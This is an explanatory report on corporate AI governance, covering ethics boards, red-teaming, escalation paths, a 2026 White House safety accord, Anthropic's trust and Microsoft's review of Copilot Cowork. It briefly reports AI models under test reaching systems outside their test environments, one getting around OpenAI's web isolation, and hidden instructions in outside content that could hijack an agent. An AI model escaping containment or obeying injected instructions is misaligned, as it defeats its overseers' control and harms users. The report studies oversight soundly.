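# Ethics review boards, expert red-teaming and escalation paths in corporate AI governance

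## The three processes and where they sit in a company

Ethics review boards, red teams and escalation paths are three processes that companies use to catch bad decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). They are part of corporate governance, the arrangements that determine who in a company may make which decisions and who checks the people making them. None of the three began with AI. Universities and hospitals have long had committees that review research on human subjects, armies and computer-security firms have used red teams to attack their own plans and networks, and banks have fixed routes for referring hard cases to more senior staff. AI adds volume and some opacity, because one system may issue thousands of recommendations a day and the people responsible for them often cannot tell how the system reached a particular one.

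### What each process is for

An ethics review board is a standing group that examines a company's AI plans against ethical standards and advises on them or decides them. Its question is "should we do this?", and often also "on what conditions?". The board works from a charter, the document that sets out its purpose, powers, members and voting rules. Much depends on whether its decisions are advisory or binding. A company may ignore an advisory decision. It must follow a binding one, because a contract, the charter or share rights oblige it to. (The word "board" is a nuisance here, since every company of any size also has a board of directors, which is a different body with legal duties of its own.)

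A red team is a group of people who try to make an AI system fail or cause harm in testing, so that the company can fix the faults. Members might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or give a document-reading system a form with a page missing. A red-teaming campaign is one such exercise with a set scope, system version, team and period. It usually produces a list of faults and a set of new safeguards, which are measures that make a harmful output or action less likely or less damaging. A red team does not decide whether the company should have built the system. A clean result means only that this team did not find a way to break the system in the period tested, which does not prove the system safe.

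An escalation path is the fixed route by which a disputed case or concern reaches someone with authority to settle it. When an employee thinks an AI system's recommendation is wrong, some companies let the employee override it on the spot. Others send the case to an adjudicator, the person or panel that decides when the first reviewer and the system disagree. Somebody must also make a holding decision about what happens to the customer while the dispute is open. Another kind of path is for concerns about a whole system. For example, an engineer who believes a product is unsafe might take the matter to executives or directors. That path may need to end with someone who has stop authority, the power to pause a test, a release or a running system without first getting approval.

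Giving all three processes to one committee may not be enough, as a story in Stackpole's *AI ethics and governance* suggests. Jeffrey Saviano, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told it in a talk. During beta testing, a development team at a large bank discovered a systemic bias that affected 5% of the bank's target customers. Management could not find a solution and took the problem to the board of directors. The directors could not agree either, so nobody dealt with it. Saviano does not name the bank, and the story is better taken as an illustration than as evidence. The testing had worked and the problem had reached the highest body in the company, but the bank had no rule for what to do when that body was deadlocked.

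### The company around them

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The directors set strategy, oversee risk, and appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the company's interest. Most directors work part-time and many sit on several boards, so they delegate detailed work to committees of their own members, such as audit or risk committees. The chief executive and other executives manage the company day to day, and the operating teams under them build, buy and run AI systems.

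Risk managers, compliance staff and internal auditors check that work as employees, while outside auditors and evaluators do comparable work under contract. Some AI companies also have embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside the company. A checker's reporting line matters more than their job title. Internal auditors commonly report to the directors' audit committee as well as to an executive, so no single executive can suppress a finding. A red team that reports only to the head of the product it is testing lacks this safeguard.

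An ethics review board has no fixed place in this structure. It may be a committee of employees, a panel of outsiders, or a separate legal body with a contract. Executives and directors make the final decision unless one of the legal instruments above makes the board's decisions binding. An escalation path runs through the structure from an operating team up to an adjudicator and, for the most serious concerns, to a committee of directors.

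Stackpole reports Saviano's advice that a company should have a formal committee of directors for technology or AI, in addition to any council of managers. The reasoning is legal. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after the crashes of its 737 Max aircraft, and Saviano draws "a direct line" from that suit to AI, arguing that directors must take responsibility for the risks on which the whole business depends. This inference from aircraft to software is persuasive for a company that uses AI on every customer's claim, but much less so for one whose staff only use it to edit emails.

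### What "independent" can mean

Nearly every description of a board, an auditor or a red team contains the word "independent". The word covers at least three different things.

Independence of pay depends on whether the checkers would earn less, now or later, after an unwelcome finding. Independence of appointment depends on who chooses the checkers and who can remove them. Independence of information depends on what the checkers can see without permission from the people they are checking, and whom they may tell.

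A reviewer can have access to information without being independent of the company, or the reverse. An employee on a company's red team may see everything, including source code, while the executive responsible for the product controls that employee's salary and job. A professor on an outside ethics board may not need the company's money but know only what was in the slides. A company typically chooses and pays the firm that audits it.

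Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives some practical tests. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may sell them, but the tests are sensible. Did the evaluator help design the controls it is now judging? Did the company narrow the scope until it excluded the major risks? Can the evaluator get enough evidence, and is it free to report bad news? The scope and evidence questions concern information. The design question does not fit any of the three senses neatly, but it is closest to pay, since a firm that criticises its own design damages its own product.

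Of the three, a lack of information is probably the hardest to detect, because checkers who have received only part of the record may not know that there is more. A contract or charter usually shows who pays them and who appoints them.

### Companies that develop AI and companies that use it

A developer trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. A user, which lawyers often call a deployer, buys or licenses a system and uses it to process loans, job applications or insurance claims. The roles overlap, since some companies do both and many users adapt a bought model with their own data. The distinction still matters because developers and users control different things.

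A developer's red team can send a fault back for retraining, but a user's red team usually cannot, and may test only as far as the supplier's contract permits. The user does decide what the system is for, which cases it handles, how much weight staff give to its output and when to switch it off, and it also meets the people affected. Typically, a developer's ethics review board considers a general capability that strangers may use for any purpose, while a user's board considers one purpose and a known group of customers.

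A company that uses AI also cannot assume that responsibility stays with the supplier or the machine. Stackpole describes an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the AI was a separate actor, but it lost and was held responsible for the chatbot's answer.

A hypothetical health insurer shows how the three processes divide the work. It pays for care at home, such as nursing visits and help with washing and dressing, and uses an AI system that recommends approving or refusing 5,000 claims a day (all figures for this insurer are invented). Before launch, an ethics review board would ask whether the system should recommend refusals at all, or only identify claims that staff can safely approve at once. A red team that includes a home-care nurse and a security engineer would then look for claims the system gets wrong, such as one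 with an unusually worded discharge letter or a scan missing its second page. After launch, a claims reviewer might disagree with a recommended refusal for a patient just out of hospital. The escalation path determines who decides, how fast, and whether the nurse keeps visiting in the meantime. If reviewers disagreed with 2% of recommendations, there would be 100 disputes a day, far too many for an ethics board that meets once a month. But if 60 of those disputes concerned the same illness, that would suggest a wider problem than individual hard cases, and the insurer should refer it back to the red team and the ethics board.

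### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Companies have mostly designed such arrangements for themselves. In the United States, the most prominent common template is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Donald Trump signed it with six company leaders: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI) and Elon Musk, whose company is called xAI in the September reports and SpaceX in the December ones. The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'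 Safety Accord*).

The text is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of it. Each company pledges to set up four "layers of controls and audits". The table lists them alongside the three processes. "Alignment" in the first row means, roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Nearest process | Where the match fails |
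|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Red team, which can test whether the controls hold | Controls run continuously, while a red-teaming campaign ends |
| 2. Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems | Red team, or the internal checkers who commission it | The team checks existing controls; a red team also looks for failures that no control covers |
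| 3. External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Red team of outsiders | An auditor may examine records and never attack the system |
| 4. Independent committee of directors | Oversee the control teams, receive their reports and those of both sets of auditors, and ensure that someone fixes the problems | Top of the escalation path for concerns | The committee deals with faults in controls, not with disputed individual cases |

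None of the accord's four layers is an ethics review board. The fourth is a little like one, but its members are company directors and their task is to see that known problems get fixed. All four layers concern how well the company controls its model, and largely presuppose that the company will train and deploy it. The directors could decide that the only adequate fix is not to release the model, but the accord does not explicitly give them that job, and it gives no one stop authority. The accord also lacks the lower part of an escalation path. This is less surprising, because the signatories made their pledges as developers, and disputes over single recommendations arise mostly at companies like the invented insurer, to which the accord does not apply.

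The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points to the lack of any stated consequence for a company that ignores it. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

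The accord originally had no deadlines, but the government's AI task force agreed some with the six companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the directors' committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the "critical areas" the new controls are to monitor remain undefined.

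Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would audit against. They might use the month to help write the standards, which might improve them, but they would then be judging their own work, which is the conflict of interest Desai warns about. Desai mainly complains that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

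Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the arrangement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with questions still open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is hard to answer under the current text, because a company can choose and pay its auditor, control the auditor's information by setting the scope, and still report that it has done what it promised.

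It is also uncertain how much the accord changes, because the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). For example, OpenAI had an internal mechanism to isolate models from the web, but the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got around it. That failure was in the first layer. If the accord adds anything, it will be through the other three layers, where people other than the builders find out whether the controls work.

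### Two general frameworks: NIST and ISO

A company outside the accord, such as the invented insurer, can use other templates. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for voluntary use by developers and users. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability; "map" covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect; "measure" covers testing and tracking of risks; and "manage" covers what the company does about them.

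Each of the three processes has a counterpart in the framework's detailed outcomes. Under "manage", the company determines whether development or deployment should go ahead, which is the ethics review board's question and one that the accord omits. Under "measure", regular assessments involve independent assessors or staff experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This allows for red-teaming but does not require it. The counterpart to escalation paths is also under "manage", which covers appeal and override after launch, and clear responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results depart from its intended use. The framework does not prescribe which body does this work, so a company can follow it whether an ethics review board or a single vice-president makes the decision to deploy.

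ISO/IEC 42001, issued in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set and pursue its aims for AI. To conform, an organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, assess how its systems may affect individuals and societies, run internal audits with impartial auditors, have top management review the results, and correct what has gone wrong. An annex lists controls, including a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. An organisation may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

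ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, unlike the European Union's legal rule on human oversight of high-risk AI, but an outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to it. The certificate covers the management system. The invented insurer could legitimately hold one and still be refusing the wrong claims, because an auditor can confirm that the insurer has a procedure for assessing risk without checking the 5,000 recommendations its AI system made that day.

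## Setting up an ethics review board

A company that founds an ethics review board has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company, and what money and information it gets. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list the options for each of these five choices and consider how far they would reduce the risk of serious harm. They had developers of the most capable models in mind. They argue from a handful of real boards without measuring what any of them achieved, so their framework is more useful for identifying the options than for proving which is best.

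They also think an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work that other parts of a company do, and that its value lies in being one more layer of defence. If so, a company should give its board the jobs that nobody else there is doing well.

### What the board is responsible for

Schuett and colleagues discuss six possible jobs for the board. Overseeing releases is probably the most useful, because a company can still prevent harm by delaying the release. The board might examine the risks itself, check another team's review, or commission one from outside. It might also set a general policy, such as releasing a smaller model first and larger ones only if nobody has seriously misused it. A company that only uses AI can do much the same. The invented insurer, for example, might start in one region, or let its system recommend approvals for three months before it recommends any refusals.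 Overseeing releases takes expertise, though, and a board that can only advise may find that executives have already announced the launch date.

A board can also help earlier, while a team is still assessing risks. Members might name hazards that the team has missed, or commission a red team. However, teams may come to rely on the board and check less carefully themselves, which is worst when the board has time only for a quick look. A board could also review the company's risk management as a whole, a bigger task that internal auditors usually perform. This could add a lot where a company has no internal audit. But few people who suit an ethics board know how to audit a risk-management system, and part-time members would struggle to find the time.

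An ethics board can also advise the company's directors. Directors depend on management for most of what they know, so an ethics board that can speak to them directly can be a useful second source. It might argue for more safety research, or warn against taking money from an investor who cares only about profit. But it usually cannot make the directors do anything, and its advice will not make them care about risk if they don't already.

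The remaining two jobs are interpreting the company's ethics principles and protecting whistleblowers. Principles are vague, so somebody has to decide, for instance, whether releasing an easily misused model is compatible with "be socially beneficial", one of Google's principles. These interpretations have some influence if the principles are public and staff take them seriously. Otherwise they risk becoming what critics call ethics washing, the use of ethical language as public relations. An engineer who has found a severe flaw and whose manager threatens to fire them may trust an ethics board more than the manager's superiors. Schuett and colleagues think whistleblower protection is a very promising role for the board but warn that it could easily make things worse, and they would want at least one board member with relevant experience.

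A board whose members meet once a month cannot do all six. The insurer already employs auditors and compliance staff, but nobody whose job is to ask whether the system should recommend refusals at all. Its board should therefore concentrate on decisions to launch a system or change its purpose.

### Legal form

The simplest board is a committee of employees. Its members know how the company works and whom to ask, and they have access to some information by default. But because the committee is internal, senior management can disband it at will, its decisions have no legal force, and a member who argues against a profitable product may be passed over for promotion.

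Microsoft, Google DeepMind and IBM all chose internal committees. Microsoft's AETHER (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee advises the company's leadership and has regularly invited engineers to its working groups. DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee by 2022, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind has since described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research projects and model releases against Google's AI principles. IBM's AI Ethics Board draws its members from across the business and relies on "focal points", employees in each business unit who handle simpler questions and refer harder ones to the board. Public information about these bodies comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, which date from 2025 or earlier. They may not have the same members and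 powers at the end of 2026, and an internal committee can lapse without any announcement.

An external board is a separate legal entity under contract to the company. It is more independent of the company's internal incentives, can bind the company through the contract, and could in principle serve several companies and build up expertise. But it is slower to learn what is happening inside the company, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give an outside body so much power.

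Meta is the exception. Its Oversight Board, which was still issuing decisions in 2025, rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a purpose trust, which is set up to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. The trust funds a limited liability company, which contracts the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members and manage the company. Because of this structure, board members have no contract with Meta that it could cancel. Meta still has some influence, since it chose the trustees and supplies the money.

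Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from stock instead of a contract. Its trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, with which they elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the right incentives for striking that balance. The number of directors the trustees elect was to grow gradually, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026) reports that it had reached four of seven by 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading publicly.

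The share offering made the trust's position clearer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing confirms that the trust can generally both elect and remove a majority of directors, and that its stock carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the stock now consists of a single share with no expiry date.

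The trust is not an ethics review board in the usual sense, because nobody submits proposals to it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They give advice and choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide what to build and release. Kevin Frazier, a law-school programme director at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for a decision to release a dangerous model to go to the directors. The trust can therefore influence almost anything Anthropic does, but it does so slowly and through other people's judgment.

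### Members

#### Appointment and removal

The first appointments matter most. Two disputed appointments helped to end Google's external council within about a week of its announcement. A company's directors can choose the first members, as they did for the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, or a temporary formation committee can, as at Meta's Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues prefer a committee because choosing well takes time and knowledge.

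Either the board or the company can choose later members. If the company chooses them, it can gradually change the board's direction without dismissing anyone. A board that chooses its own members avoids this, but they may pick people like themselves. For Meta's Oversight Board, the public and Meta's directors can suggest candidates, and a committee of the Oversight Board then vets them.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders helped choose the initial trustees, and Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

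The four trustees in office in October 2026 were the global-health executive Neil Shah, the national-security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment as the trust's own choice. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the expertise it intends trustees to have, but none of the four built their reputation in that field. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be adequate for choosing directors, but the lack of safety expertise would be a serious gap in a board that had to judge test results.

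Members leave when their terms end, when they resign, or when they are removed. Some resign in protest, as nine of the eleven members of Axon's board did together. Removal should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. If the company can remove a member for an unwelcome opinion, the other members will soon learn to keep such opinions to themselves.

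#### Size, hours and pay

Schuett and colleagues write that most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Their sample includes only five boards, one divided into American and British panels. The sizes range from 7 to 22 members. The table adds Anthropic's trust for comparison.

| Body | Members | Terms, hours and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board (as of 2023) | 22 | Three-year terms, renewable twice; part-time; reported six-figure pay |
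| Microsoft's AETHER committee (as of 2023) | 20 | Internal committee |
| Axon's first ethics board (to 2022) | 11 | Two official meetings a year; $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting and travel |
| Axon's later advisory council (as of 2023) | 11 in the US, 7 in the UK | Feedback on a limited number of products |
| Google's external council (2019) | 8 | Four meetings a year planned |
| Anthropic's trust (October 2026) | 5 seats, 4 filled | One-year terms |

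A large board can hear more cases and include more kinds of people. Members of a small board can talk and agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more. The authors' rule of thumb is "more cases, more members". They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they want the membership to represent historically marginalised communities. They are less keen on celebrities, who bring attention that the company may want for its own purposes. Senior members are useful on an advisory board because executives are more likely to listen to someone whose standing they respect.

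The time board members need depends on their role. They can comment on a policy by attending two meetings a year, but seriously checking a risk assessment before a launch may take 15 to 20 hours a week or a full-time post. Few qualified people are free to work full-time.

A member of Axon's ethics board who attended both annual meetings earned $15,000 plus travel. That is decent pay for an occasional adviser, but two thirds of it depended on meetings taking place. If a company pays by the meeting and decides when its board meets, it can reduce members' income as well as their influence by holding fewer meetings. A fixed annual fee avoids this, although the charter then needs another way to deal with members who miss meetings. Unpaid service is reasonable only for light duties, and it would probably favour people with well-paid jobs elsewhere.

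### Whether decisions bind the company

Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions are likely to be more effective than advice, and expect many companies to resist them for that reason. In 2023 the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's, and its power covered individual content decisions. An advisory board still has some leverage. It can publish its advice, its members can resign, and employees who agree with it can threaten to leave. These tactics work best at companies that fear bad publicity or depend heavily on their engineers.

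#### Why a share is easier to enforce than a contract

If a company has agreed by contract to follow its ethics board's decisions but launches a product the board has forbidden, the board cannot physically stop it. Schuett and colleagues observe that the worst legal consequence for the company is contractual liability, which usually means paying damages. The board would have to fund a lawsuit, perhaps from a budget that the company supplies. It would then have to show a loss, but the board itself loses nothing when the company releases a harmful product. The people harmed are not parties to the contract and may have no right to sue under it. A penalty clause with a stated sum would help, but a rich company might treat the sum as a cost of launching. A court could in principle order the company to obey, but common-law courts generally prefer to award money, and an order that arrived months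 after the launch would be of little use.

A right attached to shares needs much less cooperation from the company. When the trust that holds Anthropic's Class T share elects a director, that person gets a vote on the board and access to the company's records. If management refused to accept the result, the trust could use a special procedure in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, to ask a court to declare who the lawful directors are. The judge would not have to put a price on any harm or decide whether a model was dangerous. Executives who ignored the ruling would have trouble doing business, since banks and investors want to know that the people signing for a company have authority to do so.

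The share right is easier to enforce partly because it determines only who the directors are. Once in office, directors owe their duties to the company, and Anthropic's trust cannot tell them how to vote on a particular release. The trust's power is therefore indirect, though it has a strong remedy. Meta's board has direct power over a narrow matter, but only a weak remedy if Meta defies it.

The holder of a right to appoint directors also has to use it. As loops describes, one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant in early October because a director had resigned in May. The trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the company's rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore went several months without the majority it was entitled to appoint.

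#### Who can overrule the trust

How secure a share right is depends on the rules that protect the share. Before the filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company's charter, as loops read it in October, gave other shareholders no way to override the trust and allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

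The share offering gave more groups power over the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that the public can never outvote the founders, however many shares it buys. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. Employees get their own share class, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

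If that reading is correct, the critics were partly right. The trust seems well protected from outside investors, who are most likely to press for profit over safety, but not from the founders and staff acting together. This is a flaw mainly if the trust is meant to restrain the founders themselves, rather than to stop investors from corrupting a well-meaning company.

The trust's control has weakened another safeguard. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that the company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

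A company could also make a board's power binding through a promise to a public authority. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. According to Stokel-Walker, this gives the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorney general has lawyers and does not depend on OpenAI for money, so this promise may be easier to enforce than an ordinary contract with an ethics board. However, few companies will ever need such an official's approval, and most could not copy the arrangement.

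### Money and information

A company that funds its ethics review board year by year can influence it through the unspoken threat of a budget cut. Schuett and colleagues see philanthropists as the only plausible alternative source of money. A company that pays for the board itself can reduce the pressure by committing funds several years ahead and paying them through a trust, as Meta did when its Oversight Board's budget was $20 million a year. Most companies will spend far less. Money for staff may matter as much as members' fees. Axon's board relied on an outside organisation, the Policing Project, to do research, run meetings and draft reports.

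Information is harder for the board to get. A company can, even unintentionally, withhold a document, send it late, or bury the important page in an appendix. Managers' reports tend to be too positive, while whistleblowers' reports may be too negative. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective sources, and advise boards to check sources against each other. Some board members might attend project meetings as liaisons, which helps them understand the work but risks making them see the project as their own.

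Advance notice of certain plans is especially valuable to a board because it may not know what to ask for. According to loops, Anthropic must notify its trust before it takes some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

### A model charter for the insurer

The charter below creates a board of outsiders and employees for the fictional insurer, which does not need anything as elaborate as a trust. The board's decisions bind the executives, but the directors can overrule the board. All figures in the charter are invented.

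| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Task. The board decides whether, and on what conditions, the company may use AI to recommend approving or refusing home-care claims. It reviews new systems and any change in what a system may recommend. It does not decide individual claims. | A part-time board needs one clear job. The escalation path handles individual disputes. |
| 2. Standing. The directors adopt this charter. They may amend it or dissolve the board only after giving members 60 days' notice and publishing their reasons. | Directors can always abolish an internal board, but this clause stops them from doing it quietly. |
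| 3. Members. There are five outsiders (a home-care nurse, a patient or family carer, a medical ethicist, a lawyer and an AI engineer) and four employees (from claims, clinical, data and compliance teams). No member's bonus depends on the system. | Outsiders have the majority, and employees know how claims really work. Nine people can still hold a conversation. |
| 4. Appointment. Two non-executive directors and a patients' organisation choose the first outsiders. The outsiders choose their own successors after inviting public nominations, and fill any vacancy within 60 days. The directors' audit committee appoints the employees. | Executives do not pick their own reviewers. One long vacancy would cost the outsiders their majority. |
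| 5. Terms and removal. Members serve three years, renewable once. Six of the other eight may remove a member for misconduct or repeated absence, but never for an opinion or a vote. The audit committee must approve any dismissal or demotion of an employee member. | Members can disagree with the company safely, and employees are the most exposed. |
| 6. Powers. Executives may not launch or change a system without the board's approval. The directors may overrule the board by at least the same share of votes, and must give written reasons. | The directors keep their legal responsibility for the company, but must exercise it openly. |
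| 7. Deadlock. Approval needs five votes. Without them, a new system does not launch and an existing one continues unchanged. | High voting thresholds favour inaction, so a charter should state what inaction means. The bank in Saviano's story had no such rule. |
| 8. Pause. The chair and one outsider may together stop a system from recommending refusals for up to 14 days, while the board meets. | A monthly meeting is too slow for a dangerous fault. Approvals continue, so the pause does not delay care that nobody disputes. |
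| 9. Information. Members may see any document or test result about a system, and may speak to any employee without a manager present. The company answers requests within ten working days, reports serious faults unprompted, and obtains matching rights from its suppliers. | Members cannot ask about a fault they have never heard of. A supplier's contract might otherwise keep test results from them. |
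| 10. Money. The directors set the budget three years at a time. Each outsider receives $24,000 a year for about two days' work a month, and the board has $100,000 a year for experts and tests. | Neither a refusal nor a cancelled meeting changes anyone's pay. |
| 11. Publication. The board publishes each decision and its reasons within 30 days, leaving out patients' details and security weaknesses. | Publicity is the main sanction if the directors overrule the board badly. |

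Fees and the expert budget would come to $220,000 a year, or about 12 cents for each claim at 5,000 claims a day. Employees' time would cost more, and clause 9 might make some suppliers raise their prices or decline to bid.

Executives would probably oppose clause 6 most. Clause 2 is the weakest, because determined directors could give notice, publish a bland explanation and dissolve the review board two months later. To bind the directors too, the insurer would need a contract with a separate entity, as Meta has. If the directors broke that contract, a court would probably award the entity only money.

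## Reviewing a proposal, from submission to decision

A charter specifies who decides, but a board also needs a routine for turning a team's plan into a decision it can defend. This section uses the invented insurer's home-care claims system as its example proposal, starting with a form from the claims department. The insurer's figures are also invented.

### Submission

The team should submit its proposal before it signs with a supplier or announces a launch date, because objections after that cost money and embarrass people. Two pages are enough to state what the system will do, whom its mistakes could hurt, what it may do without a person's agreement, what data it uses, who supplies the system, and what the company would do without it. People often leave out the last item, and reviewers then compare the system with a perfect one instead of with the company's real alternative.

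The insurer's claims department writes that the system will recommend whether to approve or refuse 5,000 claims a day and that employees will make the final decisions. Staff now take nine days to decide a claim, and the department expects to cut this to two. The shorter wait matters to the board because waiting nine days for a nurse also harms a patient. If the department had written only "The system will support claims staff", the board would have good reason to return the form, because that description doesn't specify what the system does.

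### Triage and review at IBM and Microsoft

Somebody must then decide whether the proposal needs a full review. At IBM, employees called focal points do this triage in their own business units. IBM (2024), in an account of its AI Ethics Board's first five years, calls this the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. It covers the type of data used to develop the technology, who will use it and where, and whether somebody could repurpose it to cause harm. The focal point works with the team to reduce the risks and forwards projects to the board when necessary. The usual result is a set of "guardrails", or safeguards, for that use. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

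A focal point knows the business and can answer quickly, but also works in the unit whose project a referral would delay. IBM does not report the number of cases, referrals or refusals, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a small set of fact-based questions that employees answer about a planned product. Software then directs the employees to the requirements for the product's level of risk, and Microsoft has added quality checks on this routing. Factual questions are a good choice because a non-expert can say whether a system sends emails on its own but may not know whether that makes it "high risk".

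A proposal goes to a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's example of an effect on life opportunities is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, so the insurer's proposal would qualify. Microsoft does not allow deployments in its "restricted" categories, so some proposals never reach this review. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also describes "unsupported" uses, which are those the company did not design or evaluate a system for, or advises customers to avoid.

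For a sensitive use, specialists from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI work with the product team to identify risks, test for them and add safeguards. Microsoft describes guidance and checks before release rather than a vote by a committee. Between July 2025 and June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review. They also submitted more than 450 cases for Sensitive Use review, almost nine a week and nearly a quarter of all the cases the programme has handled since 2019. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. The subject matter changes quickly; in 2024, according to DIGIT, 77% of the programme's consultations concerned generative AI, and agents were still a growing minority.

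The review of Copilot Cowork shows how a review can change a product. Cowork is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a user's work account. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified several main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team ran its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. It cannot access data that the user cannot, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

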